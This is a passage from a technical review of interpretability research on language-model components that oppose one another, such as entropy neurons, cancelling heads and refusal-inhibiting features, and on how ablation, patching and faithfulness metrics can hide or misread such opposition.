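Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 22.2882 in GPT-2 medium writes in nearly the opposite direction to the entropy neuron 23.945. Their output vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.886, where −1 would be exactly opposite. Raising the activation of 22.2882 reduced σ and made the model more confident, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron. It can shorten the residual stream vector by cancelling a component that already points the opposite way. GPT-2 small has an even clearer pair of opposing neurons.

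In these experiments the researchers fixed the activations at chosen values, which shows what the neurons can do but not how the model normally uses them. Raising the entropy neuron's activation also sometimes reduced entropy, so the simple account of the pair is incomplete.

### Token-frequency neurons

A model with little to go on can fall back on how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer that move the predictions towards or away from these overall frequencies. The relevant direction in the space of logits is

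v_freq = log(token frequencies) − their average

To find the neurons that depend on the token-frequency direction v_freq, researchers ablated each neuron in Pythia-410M and then restored the logits' original component along v_freq. For token-frequency neurons, this removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss. Such a neuron changes thousands of logits a little, so the kurtosis test for suppression neurons would probably miss it.

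Neuron 23.417 brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, which makes the model less confident. Unexpectedly, it does this by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, because the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies.

More recent work suggests that these neurons are one part of a more general mechanism. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the final vector that encodes token frequency in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They obtained it by fitting the unembedding matrix to token counts, without running the model. The predicted probability of a token is then proportional to

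(overall frequency)^λ × (evidence from the context)

where λ measures how far the final vector points along the frequency direction. At λ = 1 the frequencies count in full, at 0 they do not count, and below 0 the model favors rare tokens over common ones. On passages from Wikipedia, λ fell as the context grew more informative, and in Llama-3.1-70B it became negative.

Any neuron or attention head that writes along this direction changes λ, so Liu and colleagues regard token-frequency neurons as examples of such components. Their evidence includes much larger models than the other studies here examined, but it is about the direction and does not identify which components in those models write to it.

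### Why training might produce these parts

The leading explanation is calibration, meaning that a model's confidence should match how often it is right. Wang and colleagues suggested the same hedging idea for negative heads. The effect of neuron 11.2378 on individual tokens fits this explanation well, as does the overconfidence of the GPT-2 versions with a constant σ. In GPT-2 medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

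However, the loss on one test set rose by only 0.03 to 0.1 in these versions, depending on model size. Either entropy neurons help only slightly, or other parts of the model took over much of their function during the additional training. Baroni and colleagues also think that losing entropy neurons is too small a change to explain all of the overconfidence.

Chat models differ in confidence from the base models they were trained from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights, and concludes that these neurons cannot explain the difference. However, it compared only the weights, so the same neurons might still be more or less active in the chat models.

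Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the many prediction and suppression neurons for the same kind of token make partly independent errors, so combining them gives a better estimate. This fits the finding that suppression neurons are active when the token they suppress is likely. But their evidence comes from weights and activations, and they did not ablate the suppression neurons to see whether calibration got worse.

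Dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, may also contribute. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M and found that the unembedding of the one trained with dropout came closer to mapping some directions to zero, which would make it easier for entropy neurons to work. Dropout is not necessary, though, since the standard Pythia models have entropy neurons without it, and Chinchilla 7B, also trained without dropout, has late layers that lower the prediction of the most likely token.

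Suppression may also correct cruder predictions that the model learned earlier. This would fit what Dahiya and Blondin found in attention heads, but the studies of suppression and entropy neurons did not track those neurons through training.

### When direct logit attribution shows almost nothing

Direct logit attribution estimates a component's effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding while holding σ fixed. For an entropy neuron, the estimate is close to zero even if the neuron strongly affects the model's confidence. The estimates can also be wrong for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared the estimate for each head with the change in the correct token's logit when they removed the head's output and recalculated σ. The estimates were off by an average of 49% of the size of a typical effect. In the version of the model with a constant σ, the error was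 zero.

A neuron with little direct attribution therefore still needs to be ablated with σ free to change. Repeating the ablation with σ frozen shows how much of the effect comes from rescaling. Papers use "direct effect" for both versions. Stolfo and colleagues freeze σ, while Baroni and colleagues recalculate it, so their figures are not interchangeable.

The distinction could matter when researchers look for components that suppress a dangerous answer, although all of these experiments used ordinary text or harmless tasks. If ablating a neuron makes such an answer more probable, the neuron may have been suppressing that answer specifically or lowering the model's confidence in all its predictions. Running the same ablation on unrelated prompts, and measuring entropy as well as the logits, would help distinguish the two cases.

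## Recognising groups of components that work against each other

Opposing components can also form groups, like the six heads in Pythia-410M that almost cancelled out the effect of eight supporting heads.

### Writers and cancellers

Wang found these heads while studying how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier research had shown that the averaged outputs of certain heads add up to a function vector, which captures the task the examples demonstrate. Adding the function vector for antonyms to a prompt with no antonym examples can make a model produce antonyms. Wang looked for candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models, and used the name "writers" for those that support the right answer and "cancellers" for those that oppose it.

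Each prompt gave four labelled pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The hidden rule in this example is that the label is A when the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the right answer is A. The hierarchical task used this rule and three other comparisons. In the modular task, the label depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The readout was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

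Wang identified and tested the two groups in three steps, using new prompts each time:

1. Screening used 192 prompts. Wang estimated each head's direct contribution to the readout and subtracted its average contribution when the example labels were shuffled. The heads that depended significantly on the labels became candidates, along with those that had the largest direct contributions in either direction. This gave 20 to 30 candidates for each model and task.
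2. Validation used 200 pairs of prompts with the same final query but different rules behind the examples. Wang took each candidate's direct contribution from the original prompt and inserted it into the run on the altered prompt.
3. Ablation used 500 prompts. Wang removed the writers, the cancellers, or both, without changing which heads belonged to each group.

The score in the validation step was the average of

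(R_head − R_altered) / (R_original − R_altered)

where R_original and R_altered are the readouts on the two prompts, and R_head is the readout on the altered prompt after the insertion. Heads with a statistically significant score of at least 0.05 were writers, and those at −0.05 or below were cancellers. Head 11.4 in Pythia-410M scored −0.22 on the hierarchical task, so its contribution moved the readout away from the original result by 22% of the full difference. Across the three models and two tasks, Wang made 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, counting a head twice if it appeared in both tasks.

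The table shows how zero ablation changed the readout, in nats, and what removing the cancellers did to accuracy.

| Model and task | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, hierarchical | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| 1B, hierarchical | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| 1.4B, hierarchical | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
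| 410M, modular | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| 1B, modular | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| 1.4B, modular | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, removing the eight writers multiplied the odds of the right label by about 0.78, while removing the six cancellers multiplied them by about 1.33. The 95% confidence interval for removing all fourteen heads ran from −0.07 to +0.07. In the other rows the writers were stronger, so the cancellers offset only part of their effect.

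The near-perfect cancellation depends on the ablation method. Under mean ablation, removing both groups from Pythia-410M lowered the hierarchical readout by 0.17. The groups' separate effects kept their directions in all six cases, so the evidence is stronger for the opposition than for the near-perfect cancellation.

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points under zero ablation, but the models could barely do these tasks before the ablation, since guessing between two labels gives 50%. The examples also don't always determine the rule. The prompt above fits the rule "the second number is greater than 3" equally well, and that rule gives B. The labels may be unbalanced. If the numbers and rules in the modular task were drawn evenly, the sum would fail the divisibility test about 71% of the time, and a model could score higher just by choosing the more common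 label more often.

Accuracy and the readout sometimes moved in opposite directions. In Pythia-1B on the modular task, replacing the writers with their averages lowered the readout by 0.40 but raised accuracy from 54.6% to 63.4%. The evidence is therefore good that the two groups push the readout in opposite directions, but weaker that the cancellers make the model worse at following rules.

The cancellers' effect depends on the content of the prompt. Wang kept the attention weights of the strongest cancelling head in each case but shuffled which token's information each weight applied to. This removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative direct contribution, which would not happen if the head pushed towards the wrong label by a fixed amount.

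Ranking heads by effect size, regardless of sign, would have missed much of this structure. For each model on the hierarchical task, Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest effects under mean ablation. These lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, the lists included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

### Good and bad neurons

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a method called NeuronLLM to look for opposing groups of neurons. They tested LLaMA 2 7B and 13B and Baichuan 2 7B on four kinds of multiple-choice question, including questions about sentiment and common sense.

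The method scales a neuron's activation from zero up to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability of the right option responds, compared with the three wrong options. It repeats this with the options in three different orders, so that lucky guesses count for less. Li and colleagues called the 100 highest-scoring neurons good and the 100 lowest-scoring neurons bad. They then silenced neurons by setting their activation to zero, or excited them by doubling it, always changing 100 neurons in total.

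In LLaMA 2 7B, doubling the good neurons raised accuracy by an average of 14.3% of its original value, and silencing the bad ones raised it by 10.8%. Combining the two raised it by 16.7%, or about 9 percentage points. Silencing good neurons lowered accuracy by 42.1%, doubling bad ones lowered it by 44.6%, and combining these lowered it by 51.4%.

The result of silencing the bad neurons is evidence that some neurons lower accuracy. The mixtures' advantage is less informative, because Li and colleagues tried eleven ratios of good to bad neurons, from all bad to all good, and reported the best, which could hardly do worse than either group alone. The mixtures also silenced one group while exciting the other, so both changes pushed accuracy in the same direction. They therefore do not show how much the groups cancel each other out in normal use. Measuring that would require silencing both groups.

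Some of these neurons probably matter for multiple-choice questions in general. In Baichuan 2, intervening on neurons listed for more than one task lowered accuracy by 53.0% on average, almost as much as the 54.2% for neurons chosen separately for each task.

### Learned facts against statements in the prompt

Two groups of components can also support different answers. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of cases, GPT-2 small preferred the false answer from the prompt to the one it should have learned in training, which in this example is "Apple".

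The same heads appear in the IOI task. The name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, were among those that most strongly promoted the false answer. The negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, provided about 70% of the total contribution against it. Both attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple". The copied word is wrong here, unlike in IOI, so these two heads support the right answer.

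Ablating both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by five, it rose to about 50%. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) had earlier found heads that favor the learned answer and heads that favor the one in the prompt. Turning down a head of the first type switched more than 80% of predictions to the answer in the prompt, but moving predictions towards the learned answer was harder.

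Heads such as 10.7 suppress copying, whether the copied statement is true or false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by replacing the false statement with a true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the heads then made GPT-2 less accurate. It answered correctly less than 90% of the time when they multiplied the heads' attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Strengthening these heads would therefore not make a model more truthful in general.

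Even the rise to 50% depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as "Honda Aviator" does for a question about its maker. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. When Campregher and colleagues changed random heads in the same layers by similar amounts, the model mostly kept repeating the false statement, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

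The intervention had a much smaller effect in a newer model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports that strengthening two heads in Llama 3.1 8B, or switching off the main copying head, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. It was unclear whether this model uses more heads for the task or the method missed the right ones. In GPT-2 small, turning the second sentence into a question raised the share from 5% to about 50% without any intervention, so the balance between the groups also depends heavily on the wording.

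### Roles that change with the task

When Wang applied the groups from one rule task to the other, writers still supported the right answer and cancellers still opposed it. The groups did not always keep these roles on tasks involving words. The hierarchical task's cancellers supported the right answer on the antonym task, and removing them from Pythia-410M lowered that answer's logit by 1.56. When the model had to name a country's capital, the cancellers from both rule tasks still opposed the right answer, with effects of 0.14 and 0.23.

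These tests measured only the logit of the right answer. Other logits may also have fallen, so we can't tell from the antonym result how much less probable the answer became. Removing only head 11.4, the group's strongest member on the rule task, had a different effect from removing the whole group. It lowered the antonym logit by only 0.07 and had no clear effect on capitals.

Li and colleagues found a similar dependence in LLaMA 2 7B. Neuron changes that improved commonsense reasoning could worsen sentiment classification, and vice versa.

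A component can support a behavior on some prompts and oppose it on others, even within what looks like a single task. Campregher and colleagues took prompts containing statements that conflict with learned facts and grouped them by the kind of answer required. In Pythia-6.9B, head 24.5 pushed the output toward the statement in the prompt when the answer was a place, but toward the learned fact when the answer was a language. Its effect averaged only 0.03 over all the prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Anyone who looked only at the average would probably have dismissed this head as irrelevant. Averaging over prompts can therefore hide opposition, just as adding up the effects of two groups can.

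### Withholding a forbidden answer

An instruction can also bring groups of components into conflict. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 chat models to answer truthfully in one word, but not to use a particular word. These instructions conflict when the forbidden word is the right answer, such as "California" for "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", but not when it is a wrong answer such as "Florida". On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one.

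The researchers divided the 7B model into 1,057 components (1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP layers and the original token vector). They took each component's output from a run in which the right answer was forbidden and inserted it into a run in which a wrong answer was forbidden. They kept the other components' outputs fixed, so this measured only the component's direct effect. They then ranked the components and inserted them cumulatively. The top 35, consisting of 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, suppressed the right answer as strongly as all 1,057 together. Matching the full effect took 36 components in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B model.

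This experiment shows that 35 components are sufficient for the suppression, but not that the model needs them. The other 1,022 components may also be active. Their direct effects must roughly cancel out, and some of them may promote the forbidden word.

The top ten suppressing heads placed an average of 19.6% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and their weights tended to lower the score of whatever token they attended to. But one head among the top twelve gave the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention, and a head outside the 35 looked more like a suppressor on both measures. Attention and weights can therefore help identify candidates for such a group, but confirming that a particular component belongs to it still requires an intervention.

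One of the heads, 27.29, attended to "California" even when the instructions forbade a different word. Wang, Wang and colleagues exploited this by forbidding the irrelevant word "floor" and describing the assistant as from California. The probability of the right answer, "California", fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and the top answer became "San Francisco". Restoring the output of only the top suppressing head made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%.

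This case is the closest in this section to a model withholding dangerous knowledge, but the answers were harmless facts, and an instruction in the prompt caused the suppression. Safety training might produce a different arrangement of components.

### Inhibiting the default refusal to answer

The groups described so far push the output in different directions, but a group can also work against another by reducing its activation. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used attribution graphs, which partially map how learned features raise or lower each other's activations as the model produces a particular token.

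When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this response. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so the refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features associated with him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" group, so the model could answer "Basketball". To test this explanation, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes responded with words that suggested uncertainty.

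The same mechanism can produce a hallucination when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited these known-answer and known-entity features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused.

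The explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) provides independent support for the general idea. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into learned features, to find directions for known and unknown entities. Steering with these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Because the autoencoders were trained on the base model, this result suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

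Both studies concern refusals caused by missing knowledge. The Anthropic study traced refusals of dangerous requests to features for harmful content, so inhibiting the "can't answer" group would not necessarily make the model comply with such requests.

### Testing whether two groups are opposed

As with single components, correlation is not enough to show that two groups are opposed. The basic test removes the supporting group A, the opposing group B and then both, and compares each result with the intact model. The joint removal shows whether B's effect depends on A:

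dependence = (effect of removing both) − (effect of removing A) − (effect of removing B)

Suppose removing A lowers the readout by 3 and removing B raises it by 1. If the groups act independently, removing both lowers the readout by 2 and the dependence is 0. If B works only by weakening A, removing B has no effect once A is gone, so removing both lowers the readout by 3 and the dependence is −1.

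In Wang's clearest case, removing the cancellers raised the readout by 0.29 with the writers in place and by 0.25 after the writers were removed. The cancellers therefore worked mostly independently of the writers, unlike copy suppression, which responds to an earlier prediction. Under mean ablation the figures were 0.29 and 0.17, which suggests more dependence. Other components may have reacted to the removals, so these figures alone do not show that one group acts directly on the other. Testing for a direct effect also requires measuring one group's activity while changing the other, as the Anthropic researchers did.

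As in Wang's study, the test should use groups fixed in advance and prompts that were not used to choose them, because components chosen for their effects on one set of prompts tend to look stronger on that set. Removing random groups of the same size helps rule out general damage. The results should be broken down by type of prompt, since a group may oppose the answer on some prompts and support it on others.

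Even a clear result does not show what the second group opposes. Campregher and colleagues could distinguish suppression of falsehoods from suppression of copying only because they found prompts on which the two explanations predicted different answers. If a group lowers the probability of a dangerous answer, researchers similarly need to test it on harmless answers that share the dangerous answer's wording or format before concluding that the group responds to the danger.

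## Measuring whether a component supports or opposes a behavior

An experimenter has to choose a readout, a value to replace the component's output, a way of estimating the effect, and a way of ranking the results. Any of these choices can hide an opposing component or make a supporting component look like an opposing one. Below, a positive effect means that the readout is higher with the component's normal output than with the replacement, so the component supports the behavior.

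### Choosing the readout

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared readouts by using each to search GPT-2 small for heads already known to matter in the IOI task. In each sentence, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then copied one head's output at a time from the original run into the altered run and measured the effect on "Mary", averaged over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

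When this search used probability as the readout, it missed head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. The altered run gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. The threshold for an opposing head was −0.027, two standard deviations (0.015 each) below the average effect of 0.003. Head 11.10 scored only −0.022, although it removed almost three quarters of the probability "Mary" had left. The logit difference has no lower bound, and the search found both negative name movers when it used that readout.

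The problem gets worse as the altered prompt makes the answer less likely. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to about 0.0005. They then detected neither negative name mover when they measured probability, but still detected both when they measured the logit difference.

Ablating a component in the original run can hit the opposite limit. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 97%, removing an opposing component can add at most 3 percentage points. Effects are also hard to see when the starting probability is very low. Suppose a chat model gives a dangerous answer a probability of one in a million, and one component has reduced the answer's odds a hundredfold. Removing that component raises the probability to only about one in ten thousand, which is a large change in the logits but a very small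 change in probability.

The logit difference ignores anything that moves both logits equally. This is useful in IOI, where a head that raises every name equally does not help the model choose between them. It is a drawback when the behavior being studied is giving any answer of a certain kind. If the logit difference compared a correct dangerous instruction with an incorrect one, a component that suppressed both equally would score zero, even if it was the main reason the model withheld the information.

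General damage to the model can also look like a specific effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the altered run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that merely disrupts the model will lower that answer's logit and so raise the logit difference. An ablation that only does damage tends to push the logit difference towards zero, so the ablated component seems to support the right answer on prompts where the model was right and to oppose it on prompts where the model was wrong.

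Other metrics have different weaknesses. KL divergence covers the whole output, and it also detected both negative name movers. But ablating a component in the original run can only increase the divergence from that run, whether the component supported or opposed the answer. Accuracy changes only when an effect is large enough to change the top answer.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) mostly used the log-probability of the right answer, partly because the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks. That choice can be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several readouts, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run.

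### Choosing the replacement value

A component that lowers the right answer's score by the same amount on every prompt would count as opposing that answer under zero ablation. It would show no effect under mean or resample ablation, because both leave the constant part of its output in place.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also tested optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a constant fitted to minimize the model's loss on the task. On the prompts used for fitting, this constant does no more damage than any other, including zero and the mean. Optimal ablation therefore helps researchers avoid exaggerating a component's importance. It also shifts every measurement towards opposition, because the fitted constant may itself help the model. A component with no effect under mean ablation could then appear to oppose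 the behavior.

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a second run, so the result can depend on how the prompt is altered. For example, head 0.10 in GPT-2 small normally helps with IOI by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling that the name is a repeat. When Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt by swapping names, the results did not suggest that this head opposed the answer. When they instead added random noise to the vector for the second "John", the head appeared to oppose the answer under both probability and KL divergence. Its effect measured by logit difference was also negative, but weaker.

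The noise appears to have broken the normal mechanism of head 0.10, which is in the first layer and reads the noisy vector directly. Its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. The noise also disrupted later heads. On ordinary prompts, the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise, they placed 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. With swapped names, they still attended strongly to one name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer an altered prompt that the model could plausibly encounter.

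Even two natural alterations can reveal different components. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", the logit difference detected only one of the three main name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every combination of method and readout detected all three. Patching shows only the components that respond to the difference between two prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda explain that replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a sentence about which country each leads can reveal components that identify the leader, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country. By the same reasoning, comparing two dangerous requests would miss a component that suppresses answers to both, but comparing a dangerous request with a similar harmless one could reveal it.

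The direction of patching matters when components contribute to the same effect. Suppose either of two heads is enough to suppress an answer. Ablating them one at a time changes nothing, so neither seems to oppose the answer. Copying each head's normal output into a run where both are inactive would reveal both. If the suppression requires both heads, ablation is the better test, because restoring only one head changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these arrangements to OR and AND gates.

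### When a later head erases an earlier output

Direct logit attribution takes the least compute of any method for assigning a sign to a component, because a single run gives every component's contribution. It can mislead if a later head removes what an earlier head wrote.

Suppose an early head writes information that the middle layers use, and the vector it writes happens to add 2 to logit(Mary) − logit(John). Once the middle layers have used it, a later head writes the negative of that vector. The two outputs cancel, and perhaps neither head has anything to do with choosing a name. But direct logit attribution gives the first head +2 and the second −2, which makes them look like a strong supporter and a strong opponent.

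Ablating the early head is more informative than ablating the later head alone. If the later head only clears away the early head's output, it would then stop lowering "Mary", but if it lowers "Mary" for some other reason, it would continue. Ablating only the later head would leave the early head's output in the stream and raise the readout by 2, so the later head would look like an opponent of "Mary" even if it only clears away that output.

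### Attribution patching

Activation patching avoids some of these errors by measuring the total effect, but it requires a separate run for every component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (normal activation − replacement activation) · gradient

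The gradient is the rate at which the readout changes as the activation changes. A single backward pass, which works back through the model from the readout, calculates it for every component. That pass and one ordinary run on each of the two prompts are enough to estimate every effect for that pair. Some papers subtract the activations in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of every result.

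The formula treats the readout as a linear function of the activation, which makes the estimate especially unreliable when opposing components respond to the one being measured. Suppose a head raises the readout by 1.00 directly but also causes a later head to lower it by 0.90. The total effect is +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = +0.01, a tenth of the true value. If it overestimates that part by 20%, the estimate is −0.08, and a supporting component appears to be an opposing one.

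AtP\*, the method that Kramár and colleagues developed, includes a step called GradDrop to reduce this problem. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and recalculates every estimate. Blocking the layer that contains the later head removes the indirect effect, so the estimate for the first head rises to 1.00. GradDrop then adds up the sizes of the estimates, ignoring their signs, and divides by one less than the number of layers. If the model in the example has 12 layers, the estimate is

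(1.00 + 10 × 0.01 + 0) / 11 = 0.10

The zero comes from blocking the layer that contains the first head. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the head now ranks high enough for someone to notice it and measure it properly.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia-12B with a prompt about which country Barcelona is in. They examined the three most important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed and GradDrop had recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so later components must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation of this kind cannot explain why attribution patching missed it. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

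AtP\* also recalculates the attention weights instead of relying on the gradient, which is close to zero when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. But its final scores are absolute values, so they show how much a component matters but not whether it supports or opposes the behavior. Someone looking for opposing components has to measure the highest-scoring components directly to recover the sign.

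A similar cancellation can occur inside a single attention head. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) consider a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information. Lowering the attention score of one token shifts attention to the other and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient for each score is zero, even though lowering both would change the output. Their method, GIM, changes the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of altering several scores together. Its scores are therefore not interchangeable with the results of ablating a single component.

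### Corrections from 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second term to the estimate:

corrected effect = first estimate + ½ δᵀHδ

In the formula, the first estimate approximates how much the replacement changes the readout, δ is the replacement activations minus the normal ones, and H describes how the gradient changes with the activations. A positive first estimate therefore suggests that the component opposes the behavior, because replacing it raises the readout. The reliability score is the size of the second term, the correction, divided by the size of the first estimate. A higher score means the estimate is less reliable. When the score is near or above 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate or larger, and the estimate's sign may be wrong if the two have opposite signs.

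In GPT-2 small, attribution patching estimated head 4.11's effect on IOI at 0.174, when the true effect was 0.765. This ranked the head 27th instead of 7th. Its reliability score of 1.32 correctly flagged the estimate as doubtful, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404, which moved the head to 12th. In general, the score catches most bad estimates but also produces many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

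The correction can also increase the error. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error after dividing the change in activation into five smaller steps and correcting each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
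| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The large errors on factual questions matter for unlearning research, which often concerns factual knowledge. The facts in these tests were harmless, but nothing suggests that the estimates would be better for dangerous ones. On a separate set of prompts in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report an error of 1.0% for attention heads with their correction, compared with 2.9% for AtP\* and 4.4% for plain attribution patching. This comparison may not be fair, because they had to write their own version of AtP\* and they describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues.

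Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors in their estimates to adjust the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call their version Guided-AP. On a single prompt, the errors for different neurons often have the same sign, so Guided-AP measures a small sample and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. It then uses its remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

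Guided-AP can also learn each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts. On factual questions, this cut the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On IOI, it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think selection bias may be responsible, because they made exact measurements mainly where the estimates were large. Both kinds of adjustment can also reverse the sign of a small estimate, so if the true effect is close to zero, a corrected score is weak evidence that a component opposes the behavior.

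### Signed and absolute rankings

After scoring every component, researchers usually keep the highest-ranked ones and call them the circuit for the behavior. Ranking by signed score puts the strongest supporting components at the top and the strongest opposing ones at the bottom, so keeping only the top components excludes those that oppose the behavior. Ranking by absolute score puts both kinds near the top but doesn't show which support the behavior and which oppose it. The two rankings suit different purposes, and a list of "important heads" is hard to interpret without knowing which ranking produced it.

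Researchers commonly judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the readout and "nothing" means that every component has been ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the intact model. Leaving out opposing components can push f above 1, as happens when the IOI circuit lacks its two negative name movers.

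Opposing components also make a value of 1 ambiguous. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a circuit can seem complete when it contains only half of the supporting components and none of the opposing ones. They call this an unsolved problem.

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used faithfulness for two different purposes, and their benchmark MIB has a separate score for each. Both scores average over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections between components to all of them:

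- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f. Higher is better, so it rewards methods that find supporting components and leave out opposing ones.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f|. Lower is better, and the aim is to reward methods that find components with any strong effect, whether positive or negative.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang obtained a CPR of 2.24 with their five-step correction. Their circuits therefore had, on average, more than twice the full model's effect on the readout, probably because the circuits left out opposing connections. Edin and colleagues list a CPR of 0.97 for a method that directly trains its circuits to reproduce the model's behavior, and 0.25 for random circuits. The method that copies the model most closely looks much worse on CPR than one that exaggerates the behavior.

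CMD corrects for this by penalising values of f above 1, but it can also penalise a method that correctly identifies opposing components. For example, suppose a model has four components with additive effects of −3, +2, +2 and +1, for a total of 2. The table shows the circuit's faithfulness as components are added one at a time in the order given by each ranking.

| Components in circuit | Signed ranking adds | f | Absolute ranking adds | f |
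|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 1.0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +2 | 2.0 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1 | 2.5 | +2 | 0.5 |
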